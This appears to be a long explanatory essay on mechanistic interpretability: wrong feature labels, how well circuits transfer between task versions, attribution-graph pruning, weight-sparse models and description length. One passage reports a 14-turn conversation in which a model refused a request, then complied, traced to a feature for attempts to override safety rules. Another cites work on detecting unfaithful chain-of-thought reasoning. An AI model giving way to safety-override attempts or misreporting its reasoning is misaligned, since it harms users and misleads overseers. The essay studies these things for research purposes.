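A different feature, in a later layer, had the label "references to coffee", but it was active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". When given the unfinished sentence "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally continued with "coffin". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model used words like "casket" instead. The feature apparently responds to the letters "coff". Another feature, supposedly about hazards and influential experiences, responded to the word "exposure" even in a passage about photography.

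Ronge and colleagues looked for problems and reported examples, so their study doesn't measure how common such labels are, but the "coff" example shows how a wrong label can go unnoticed. Most text containing "coff" is about coffee, so anyone who checked the label against typical examples would have found that it fit.

Even a correct label may not tell a reader what a feature does to the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied features that researchers select because their activity varies with the model's answers. For features whose removal had an effect, they predicted whether removal would raise or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions based on how activity and answers vary together were right in 17% to 35% of cases, while predictions based on the model's sensitivity to small changes were right in 91% to 97%.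 The first method did worse than guessing, perhaps because it uses only the last position in the text and so predicts no change for features that are active elsewhere.

### Why a plausible explanation can be dangerous

A reader who can't inspect the model can judge an explanation by little except whether it seems reasonable. This helps them catch absurd errors but not the most likely ones. Suppose a feature makes a chatbot more likely to mention coffee, but also more likely to use the word "coffin". An engineer would probably look again if the label said the feature was about coffins, but would have no reason to if it said "references to coffee". The engineer might then suppress the feature to stop the chatbot from recommending coffee, and find that the chatbot also avoids the word "coffin".

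Selection makes this worse, because researchers who try several settings are likely to keep the circuit that makes sense to them, and programs that write labels are built to produce text that fits the examples. An explanation has often been filtered for plausibility before readers see it, so its plausibility is weak evidence that it is true. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that people also like a single coherent story and are uncomfortable with several that conflict. They may therefore not ask whether other explanations would have fitted equally well.

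### Is it a defect to have several valid explanations?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for one correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that every network has a single true decomposition. Biologists can explain the same organism at the level of molecules, cells or organs without having to decide which level is the real one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that evidence in any science is finite, so several incompatible explanations can fit all of it. On one view the paper describes, researchers can use features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

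A heart can be explained in terms of cells or in terms of valves and pressure, and the two explanations are compatible because they have different levels of detail. This comparison with biology doesn't settle the matter, because *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found thousands of conflicting explanations even with the purpose and level of detail held fixed. "Early layers" and "late layers" are also different answers to the same question.

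Whether such a conflict matters depends on what the explanations predict. If two explanations of the "exclusive or" network predict different results when a certain unit is switched off, researchers can test them by switching it off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends targeted interventions of this kind where a network may have several independent routes to the same answer. If each explanation turns out to describe a real route, both are true but incomplete, and the reader needs to know about both. If no experiment that matters to the reader could separate two explanations, the reader can choose the more convenient one with little harm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would go further and treat the simpler one as more likely to be true.

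Presenting one explanation as the only one is a defect when nobody has tried to rule out the others, but having several explanations is not a defect in itself.

### What to tell the reader

Readers need a measure of how stable an explanation is, similar to error bars. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, but their own average was 0.56. For statements in official documents, Mahale proposes reporting the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement. Even a lenient standard would require 80%, and the share in that study was 41%.

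However, a reader can't tell from an average overlap which parts to trust. It would be more useful to report how often each connection appeared, any rival explanations, and the tests that the explanation failed. Wang and colleagues reported failed tests when they published the removals that broke their circuit. For a label, the most informative tests use near misses such as "coffin", because a wrong label is most likely to pass on ordinary examples.

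For the film network, such a note might read:

In 100 repeats with different samples of reviews, the link from negating words to "denied criticism" appeared in 96, and the link from running times appeared in 41. With other settings, we found a second route to the same score that does not use "denied criticism". The circuit gives the wrong answer for "Not only boring but endless".

The note takes about twenty seconds to read. An engineer who knew nothing about circuits could still see that the link from running times is doubtful, and that removing "denied criticism" might not change the score.

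## How far does an explanation hold beyond the examples it came from?

Researchers find most explanations by studying a limited set of examples, and even a true and stable explanation may not hold outside that set. For example, a circuit found with short film reviews may not explain how the network handles long ones. An explanation may also account for only one behaviour, as when a circuit explains why GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" but not why it outputs a name at all. Finally, it may account for only part of an output, since most circuits explain a single word of a language model's answer, which can run to hundreds of words.

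### Coverage and precision

Two measures of scope come from anchors, the conditions that Hase and Bansal tested on students. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor's coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the condition. Its precision is the share of those inputs for which the model gives the expected output.

Suppose the film network has scored 1,000 reviews, and a researcher wants a condition under which it answers "positive".

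| Condition | Reviews that meet it | Marked positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The review contains a negating word | 300 | 195 | 65% | 30% |
| A negating word comes at most two words before a word of criticism | 80 | 72 | 90% | 8% |
| The same, except in reviews that contain "not only" | 70 | 69 | 99% | 7% |

The method looks for the condition with the highest coverage among those that reach a minimum precision. If the minimum is 95%, it chooses the last condition, which is right for 69 of the 70 reviews it applies to and doesn't apply to the other 930.

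Both numbers depend on the reviews as well as the network. Ten of the 80 reviews in the second row contain "not only", and the network marks three of those ten as positive. If professional critics used the phrase in 40 of 80 such reviews, the precision of the second condition would fall from 90% to about 64%, even with the same network and explanation. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless readers know where the inputs came from.

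For circuits, Barez and colleagues define coverage differently, as the share of inputs on which disabling the circuit changes the result by at least some minimum amount. This can reveal that a circuit has little effect on many inputs, which an average can hide. Suppose disabling "denied criticism" lowers the score by 0.50 for four reviews and by 0.02 for six others. The average effect is 0.21, but with a minimum of 0.10, the coverage is only 40%.

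Barez and colleagues also suggest rewording each input and checking whether the effect $s$ of disabling the circuit stays the same. For each input, they calculate

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{mean}(s^2)},$$

which is 1 if the effect is identical for every wording. If disabling the circuit lowers the score by 0.4 for three wordings of a review and has no effect for a fourth, the result is 0.75.

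### Circuits on other versions of a task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well circuits carry over from one version of a task to another. They used GPT-2 small and two larger models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Besides the task with Mary and John, the models had to recall which object was in which box, add numbers, and continue a repeated sequence of names. For each version, they used 600 prompts to search for a circuit, kept the 5% of connections that mattered most, and tested the result on 200 other prompts.

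They scored each circuit with

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is an empty circuit. Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 4 points and the empty circuit has no preference. A circuit that prefers the right answer by 3 points scores 0.75, and one that prefers it by 5 scores 1.25. A circuit that prefers the wrong answer by 2 points scores −0.5. So a negative score means that the circuit pushes the model further towards the wrong answer than an empty circuit does.

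The table shows four pairs. In the first three, A and B are versions of one task, and in the last they are different tasks.

| A and B | A's circuit on A | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | B's circuit on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in Llama: "What is the sum of" and "How much is" | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Boxes in Qwen: asking about the first and the last of eight objects | 0.80 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 0.93 |
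| Mary and John in GPT-2: names, and letters such as "Person X" | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Different tasks in GPT-2: Mary and John, and repeated sequences | 0.63 | 0.24 | −0.47 | 0.60 |

Rai and colleagues count a circuit as transferring to another version of a task if it does about as well there as that version's own circuit, allowing for chance differences between test prompts. In the box task, the circuit for the last object transfers to questions about the first, but the circuit for the first object fails on questions about the last. Perhaps finding the last object requires everything in the first-object circuit plus something more. Across 136 pairs of versions, circuits transferred in both directions in 43, in only one direction in 86, and in neither in 7.

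These totals overstate how much wording matters. The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, and nearly all of those differ in the length of the list or the position of the object. Rewording made little difference in the addition task, where every circuit scored at least 0.96 on the other phrasings. The standard for failure is also strict. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth object counted as failing on questions about the fourth because it scored 0.92, against 0.98 for the fourth object's own circuit.

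Some of the differences may also come from the search for circuits rather than from the model. In GPT-2, a circuit found with sentences that mention John before Mary scored 0.89 on sentences with an extra clause, while the circuit found with those longer sentences scored only 0.56. A search that always found the best circuit would not produce this result. Still, the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 in the box task is too large to dismiss, and nobody could have predicted it from questions about the first object alone.

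*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports the general conclusion with a different method. It traced a separate circuit for each prompt in the task with Mary and John and found no single circuit for the task in any of three models. The circuits varied with the structure of the prompt but fell into a small number of groups.

Testing on a more varied dataset doesn't solve the problem, because one circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit in GPT-2 using an equal mix of prompts about Mary and John and prompts with repeated sequences. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks, although the circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on the Mary and John prompts. Across all the mixtures they tried, 88% to 99% of the circuit's connections also appeared in at least one of the two single-task circuits. A reader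 who saw only the good score might conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way. With a cruder search method, two of nine pairs of tasks did not show this effect.

Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching for a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two versions in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Someone also has to work out what the prompts in a group have in common, because a reader who knows only that a circuit explains group 3 can't tell whether it applies to a new prompt.

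### Does a feature respond whenever its label applies?

Coverage and precision are useful for features too. The "coffee" feature that responded to "coffin" lacked precision, because it was active on text that its label did not fit. A feature can also lack coverage if it stays inactive on text that its label fits. Researchers can easily miss this if they look only at texts that activate the feature.

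Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features fail to activate on texts similar to those that activate them. They collected 15 short texts that activated a feature and had a language model write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They did not give the language model a label for the feature, so a badly worded label could not affect the result.

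Most features in a dictionary of about a million, made for Google's small model Gemma 2, responded well to new texts similar to their original examples. Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues describe this as many features with poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the total. Some of the 82 may have done poorly by chance, because ten texts is a small sample. A feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would respond to five or fewer out of ten about 15% of the time.

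On the other hand, 6% may be too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the features they sampled because those features were rare or needed more context than a short excerpt provides. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. One known cause is that a general feature, such as "mathematics", can stay inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active.

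The low scores could also mean that the language model wrote bad imitations. To check this, people compared new texts with a feature's original examples, without knowing whether the new texts had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the texts that had not activated it as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that had. So the low scores were usually due to the features rather than the imitations.

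Broad labels are riskier than narrow ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 most promising features and inserted a few words associated with each one into text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded to the inserted words. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

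No feature passed all the tests. The tests were strict, because a feature had to be completely unaffected by changes in style and vocabulary, so one that failed might still play some part in reasoning. But calling it a "reasoning feature" would greatly overstate its scope, since an engineer who used it to detect reasoning might mostly be detecting the word "wait".

### One word or a whole answer

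A language model writes one token at a time, with a separate pass through the network for each. Most circuit tests examine a single pass and compare the probabilities the model gives to two tokens, such as "Mary" and "John". These tests are hard to apply to a long answer. There may be thousands of acceptable answers, so there is no obvious pair to compare, and each word depends on the words the model has already written.

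Researchers choose tasks with short answers for circuit studies, and even "60" can be too long if a model splits it into several tokens. Rai and colleagues studied addition only in Llama because the other two models split most two- and three-digit numbers this way.

One way to explain a longer passage is to trace it back to the prompt. Suppose a model reads "Ann has 3 apples and buys 4", writes "3 + 4 = 7", and then writes "seven". If 20% of the influence on "seven" comes directly from the 3 in the prompt and 80% comes from the 7 that the model wrote, a method that counts only direct influence gives the 4 no credit. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that also follows indirect routes. If the 7 depends equally on the 3 and the 4, the 3 gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the credit, and the 4 gets 40%. For models that also read images,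 *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a related method that combines many such routes in a single calculation. These methods can explain a whole passage, but they show only which parts of the prompt mattered, not how the model added the numbers.

Other researchers keep the internal detail but divide the answer into parts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) makes one attribution graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. A long answer still requires many graphs, and the second method leaves out unselected tokens.

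Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations averaged over each turn of a conversation, instead of on the activations for single tokens. Each turn therefore has at most 128 active features per layer, however long it is. Averaging removes details that change from word to word and keeps what the words have in common. In one example, a model wrongly answered that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the single-token features showed only that the text was about numbers and digits.

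Averaged features are less precise about any particular text than ordinary ones. Using only the feature labels, an AI judge picked the right turn out of ten 95.0% of the time with the best list of ordinary features and 73.9% of the time with averaged ones. But when it compared the same two lists for how completely they described a turn, it preferred the averaged features 79.7% of the time.

Der and colleagues used their method on a 14-turn conversation in which a model refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Following the strongest links back from the nonsense, they found a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and behind it features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. This is a plausible account of something no single-token graph could easily show. However, the researchers picked the chain by hand and had tested the links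 by intervention only in other conversations, of two, four and six turns. The links predicted the effects of interventions less well as the conversations got longer, so they may be unreliable at 14 turns.

### The quarter of prompts that worked

Published examples are often the ones where a method succeeded. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were unusually open about this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They estimated that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their case studies existence proofs and a biased sample. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

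In the best-known example, the model was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and wrote the rhyming line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active before it began the second line, and suppressing them changed the ending. This is good evidence that the model planned the rhyme in this poem, but not that it always plans its rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either the model doesn't always plan or their tools missed some of the plans.

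One example is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead, but a claim about what a model usually does requires a sample chosen without regard to its results and a count of the failures. The figure of a quarter doesn't fully meet this standard, because the researchers chose the prompts themselves and decided what was satisfying. It still gives readers some idea of what to expect if they try the method on their own prompts. Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often report neither failures nor coverage.

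The missing three quarters matter most to an auditor who finds nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their method would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance they would have missed one.

Automation lets researchers select from far more examples. Patel and colleagues had a language model annotate attribution graphs for 1,000 short excerpts from Wikipedia and rate how interesting they were. They then reviewed the top ten by hand and presented two. A reader who saw only those two graphs would have a very misleading idea of a typical one, which Patel and colleagues avoid by reporting all three numbers. The numbers don't give a success rate, because nobody examined the other 990 by hand.

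### Narrow and exact, or wide and approximate?

The narrowest explanations cover a single input. *Query Circuits* argues that such explanations are necessary because a circuit for a general capability doesn't show why a model answered a particular query as it did. But a single-input explanation isn't enough for an auditor, who needs to know how the model treats everyone.

A collection of narrow explanations can cover more inputs than a single one, but it soon becomes hard to manage. The most precise condition for the film network applies to 7% of reviews. Covering 90% of reviews with conditions that each apply to 7% would take at least 13, even if none overlapped. As with the loan network's thirty exceptions, the alternative is to accept an explanation that is wrong about some inputs. This can be the better choice if the errors are small or easy to recognise, but not if they are concentrated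 in the cases the reader cares about.

Researchers can't avoid this trade-off, but they can state which side they have chosen. Barez and colleagues make this the first step of their evaluation procedure. Before applying a method, researchers should specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and a set of tests with clear criteria for success. If they decide afterwards, they can too easily limit the scope to whatever worked.

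The claim should be no broader than the tests. "We found the circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify names" is too broad for the results of Rai and colleagues. A more accurate claim would be that a circuit with 5% of the connections scores 0.73 on sentences with two named people, 0.56 when letters replace the names, and 0.42 when there are three people. It would also help to add that the score measures only which name the model rates as more likely.

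The number of tests matters as well. An explanation that holds for all 30 of 30 randomly chosen inputs may still fail on almost one input in ten, because an explanation with that failure rate would pass all 30 tests about one time in twenty. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 inputs without a failure. The result still applies only to inputs from the same source, so testing 300 short film reviews doesn't show whether the explanation holds for long ones.

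## How is an accurate explanation judged when it is too large to read?

An explanation usually needs more parts to cover more inputs or match the network more closely, and eventually it becomes too large for people to read. Attribution graphs reach that size almost immediately, so researchers shrink them and need a way to judge whether the gain in readability justifies the loss of accuracy.

### How an attribution graph reaches a million edges

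Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku and its rhymes. It relies on a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a component will output from what goes into it, instead of rewriting the activations at one point. The researchers build a graph for one prompt in four steps:

1. Replace the parts of the model that process each token separately with the transcoder's features.
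2. Measure how far the replacement is from the original on this prompt, and add the difference back so that the output matches exactly. Each correction becomes an "error node", which affects other nodes but has no explanation itself.
3. Fix the attention patterns, which determine where the model moves information from, at the values they had on this prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple multiplication.
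4. Draw a node for every active feature at every token, as well as for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely outputs, and calculate all the edges between them.

The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\rightarrow t}=a_s\,w_{s\rightarrow t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s\rightarrow t}$ is the weight that connects the two. If a feature for negating words has a strength of 2.0 and its weight to "denied criticism" is 0.3, the edge is 0.6. The sum of all the edges into a feature determines whether it becomes active.

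Without the corrections in step 2, the best replacement for a small research model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

About a hundred features are active at each token, so a prompt of 20 tokens has about 2,000 active features and two million pairs of them. A feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same token or a later one, which leaves roughly a million possible edges. Doubling the prompt's length quadruples that number.

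Even a graph of this size can leave out what the reader wants to know. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that step happened through attention, which the method holds fixed.

### What pruning removes

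Dropping the weakest edges would be a crude way to shrink a graph, because a feature with no direct edge to the output can still act on it through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore calculate each node's influence along every path. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node is

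$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I,$$

where $A$ covers direct effects, $A^2$ covers paths of two steps, and so on.

Suppose the film network's score receives +3 from "denied criticism" and −1 from a feature for running times. Their influences are 0.75 and 0.25. "Denied criticism" depends equally on features for negating words and for criticism, so each of those has an influence of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The running-time feature depends entirely on a feature for the word "hours", so that feature also has an influence of 0.25. The total is 2.0. If pruning keeps the most influential nodes up to a limit of 80% of the total, it keeps "denied criticism" and its two sources, which account for 75%. It removes the whole branch about running times, because adding either node in that branch would exceed the limit.

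By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. They chose these thresholds by hand and call them "arbitrary".

Influence is a reasonable basis for pruning. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in the second feature when the researchers switched off the first.

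The table shows one prompt at four thresholds. The model had to complete the acronym in "The International Advanced Security Group (IA".

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. It is different from the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on their circuit. Going from 236 nodes to 137 removes 99 nodes and lowers the score by 0.04. Going from 55 to 27 removes only 28 nodes but lowers the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node.

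The choice of accuracy score can change how two explanations compare. Ameisen and colleagues also use a "replacement score", which counts only paths that lead from the prompt to the output without passing through an error. For one prompt, they compared graphs from a transcoder whose features affect only their own layer and from one whose features can affect every later layer. The completeness scores were almost the same (0.78 and 0.80), but the replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61.

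A graph's complexity also depends on the length of its paths, since a reader has to follow them to learn how the prompt led to the output, and short paths are easier to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoder produced a path of seven features that were all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them, and the average path length fell from 3.7 to 2.3. But if the model strengthens "Copenhagen" layer by layer, the shorter graph describes a different process from the one that took place.

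Many graphs remain large after pruning, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues consider this "too much information to interpret all at once", so they built an interactive viewer in which a researcher can follow one path at a time.

### How many edges does each level of faithfulness need?

Researchers can compare a circuit's size with its accuracy in much the same way, by adding edges in order of importance and measuring faithfulness as the circuit grows. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, did this for two versions of GPT-2 small that were trained further on the same billion tokens. The standard version was trained normally, while the robust version also received adversarial training, which makes small changes to the input that are computed to cause errors.

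Both versions completed more than 99% of the sentences about Mary and John correctly. The robust version looked simpler internally, with 1,196 sparse autoencoder features active on these sentences, compared with 1,612 in the standard version. Elimadi wanted to know whether the robust version also had a smaller circuit.

The full graph had 156 nodes and 32,491 edges. Elimadi tested circuits of 512, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 edges and so on, and recorded the first size that reached each level of faithfulness.

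| Faithfulness | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 70% accuracy the standard model has the smaller circuit, at 80% and 85% the two models tie, and at 90% and 95% the robust model's circuit is much smaller. So which model counts as simpler depends on how much accuracy the reader demands. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit, because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly. With that cutoff the robust model's circuit is never the larger one, though the cutoff is itself a choice.

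The gaps in the table also depend on the exact threshold and how it is applied. The standard model scores 0.89 with 2,000 edges, so at a threshold of 89% it would need twice as many edges as the robust model instead of four times as many. The robust model's score falls from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000, then rises to 0.98 with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the standard model would need 16,000 edges and the robust model 8,000, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one.

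The general result was more consistent than the exact ratios. Three other robust versions, and another pair of models trained on different text, showed the same pattern at 90% and 95%. Still, the result comes from one task and one small model. The edge counts are also the smallest that one search method found, so a better search might find smaller circuits.

Reducing the whole curve to one number, such as the area under it, would be misleading here. The area favours the standard model (0.87 against 0.60) because that model does better among the small circuits that Elimadi considers too inaccurate to use.

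Sizes are also hard to compare across papers. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the same task has 26 attention heads, which can't be compared directly with Elimadi's 1,000 edges because edges are connections between components.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers can train a model that needs a smaller explanation, instead of shrinking the explanation itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for training to spread one concept over many neurons.

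Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by the number of edges in the smallest circuit that could still do a task, averaged over 20 tasks. Each task was a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program learned an on/off switch for every node, trying to make few mistakes with few nodes switched on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which for the usual measure of loss means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

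The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit does the task almost perfectly by itself. In general, removing a task's circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on that task.

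Even this circuit's size depends on what one counts. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes it as five channels that carry information between layers, two neurons, one channel for finding the mark, and one for copying it.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list should dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment above the list. These predictions are better evidence of the explanation's usefulness than its small size.

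Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and performs better, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. They expect that explaining complex behaviour in more capable models would require extremely large circuits even with this method, and that people might need automated tools to understand them.

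Gao and colleagues tried using sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between their activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. They describe these results as preliminary.

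Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at a time, apart from those in the attention heads. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability. Some respond to words in the prompt, one represents hunger, and others promote verbs such as "eat".

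Korznikov and colleagues tried 16 prompts. For 15 of them, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95%. Those circuits had between 3 and 49 neurons, with a median of 12.

The smallest circuit is one of the least satisfying. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons reproduce 96% of the probability of "mirror". But when the researchers removed those three, the model kept 90% of the original probability, so it must have other routes to the same word. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit tends to stop once it finds one of these routes. The 49-neuron circuit for "door" is much harder to read, but removing it leaves less than 2% of the original probability.

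These circuits have a median of 12 neurons, but they aren't necessarily simpler than OpenAI's. Each one explains a single word in a single sentence, while Gao and colleagues required a circuit to work across a whole task. Korznikov and colleagues also left attention heads out of the count.

### How long is the proof?

Gross and colleagues took a stricter approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using the method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. They studied small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers, and turned explanations of these models into short proofs of their minimum accuracy.

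An explanation can shorten a proof about a network. Suppose a network has to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Testing every input would take 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. If a researcher explains that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can check the part about attention one pair of numbers at a time, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 checks, and the part about copying with 64 more. This makes the proof about 4,000 times shorter.

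The shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy. If the network attends only slightly more to 10 than to 9, three 9s together might outweigh a 10. The program hasn't run the network on those inputs, so it has to count them as failures. The network might be right 99.9% of the time while the proof guarantees only 90%.

This measure is hard to satisfy with a plausible but false explanation. The bank's salary explanation, for instance, couldn't support a valid proof about applicants in general, because the network's decisions don't depend on the salary answer. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations led to better guarantees. They also found that small errors with no obvious pattern accumulate and that a proof has to allow for all of them, which is a serious obstacle to using proofs on larger models.

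However, proof length measures a computer's work, not a reader's. In the example, a computer does the 4,160 checks, and the reader needs only the sentence about attention and copying. The proof shows that the sentence captures something real about the network, but not that a person could follow it. A different explanation might save just as much computing but take fifty pages to write down.

### How long is the description?

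Description length puts size and accuracy on the same scale by measuring both in bits. The total for an explanation $E$ of some data $D$ is

$$L(E)+L(D\mid E),$$

where $L(E)$ is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down and $L(D\mid E)$ is the number needed to correct its mistakes.

Suppose the three rules for the film network match it on 9,400 of 10,000 reviews. If half of the reviews are positive, listing the verdicts without any explanation takes 10,000 bits, one per review. With the rules, only the 600 exceptions need to be listed, which takes about 3,270 bits. The rules themselves are about 190 characters, or 1,500 bits, so the total falls to roughly 4,800 bits.

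Researchers can also use description length to decide how much detail to include, a choice Ameisen and colleagues had to make by hand. For example, adding the line "Ignore a negating word that belongs to 'not only'" takes about 400 bits. The line is worth adding if it corrects 200 of the 600 mistakes, which saves about 850 bits, but not if it corrects only 50, which saves about 200 bits.

But this way of deciding weights every mistake equally. An exception that applies to one review in a thousand will rarely justify the bits needed to describe it, even if it is the case an auditor most needs to know about.

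The number of bits also depends on what the reader already knows. The 1,500 bits for the film rules don't include a list of the words that count as criticism, because anyone who speaks English can recognise them. Readers have no such shared vocabulary for a language model's features, so a full description has to include what each one means.

At 95% faithfulness, Elimadi's circuit for the standard model has 16,000 of the 32,491 edges, and the circuit for the robust model has 2,000. Specifying which edges belong to the circuit takes about 32,500 bits for the standard model and about 10,800 for the robust model, so the standard model's circuit is eight times as large in edges but only three times as large in bits. Specifying all 32,491 edges takes almost no bits, since "all of them" is enough, but that doesn't make the whole network easy to explain. A list of edges is only a small part of the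 description, and most of the length should come from saying what the parts do.

Researchers can also use description length as a goal when they split a network into parts. Gao and colleagues mention attribution-based parameter decomposition, which aims to minimise the length of a description of the network's mechanisms. The method splits the network's weights into a sum of simple components so that only a few matter for any one input.

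### Are 300 nodes a small graph?

These measures can rank explanations, but they provide no threshold for when one is small enough to read. Researchers disagree about whether their graphs are small enough, even when the graphs are of similar size.

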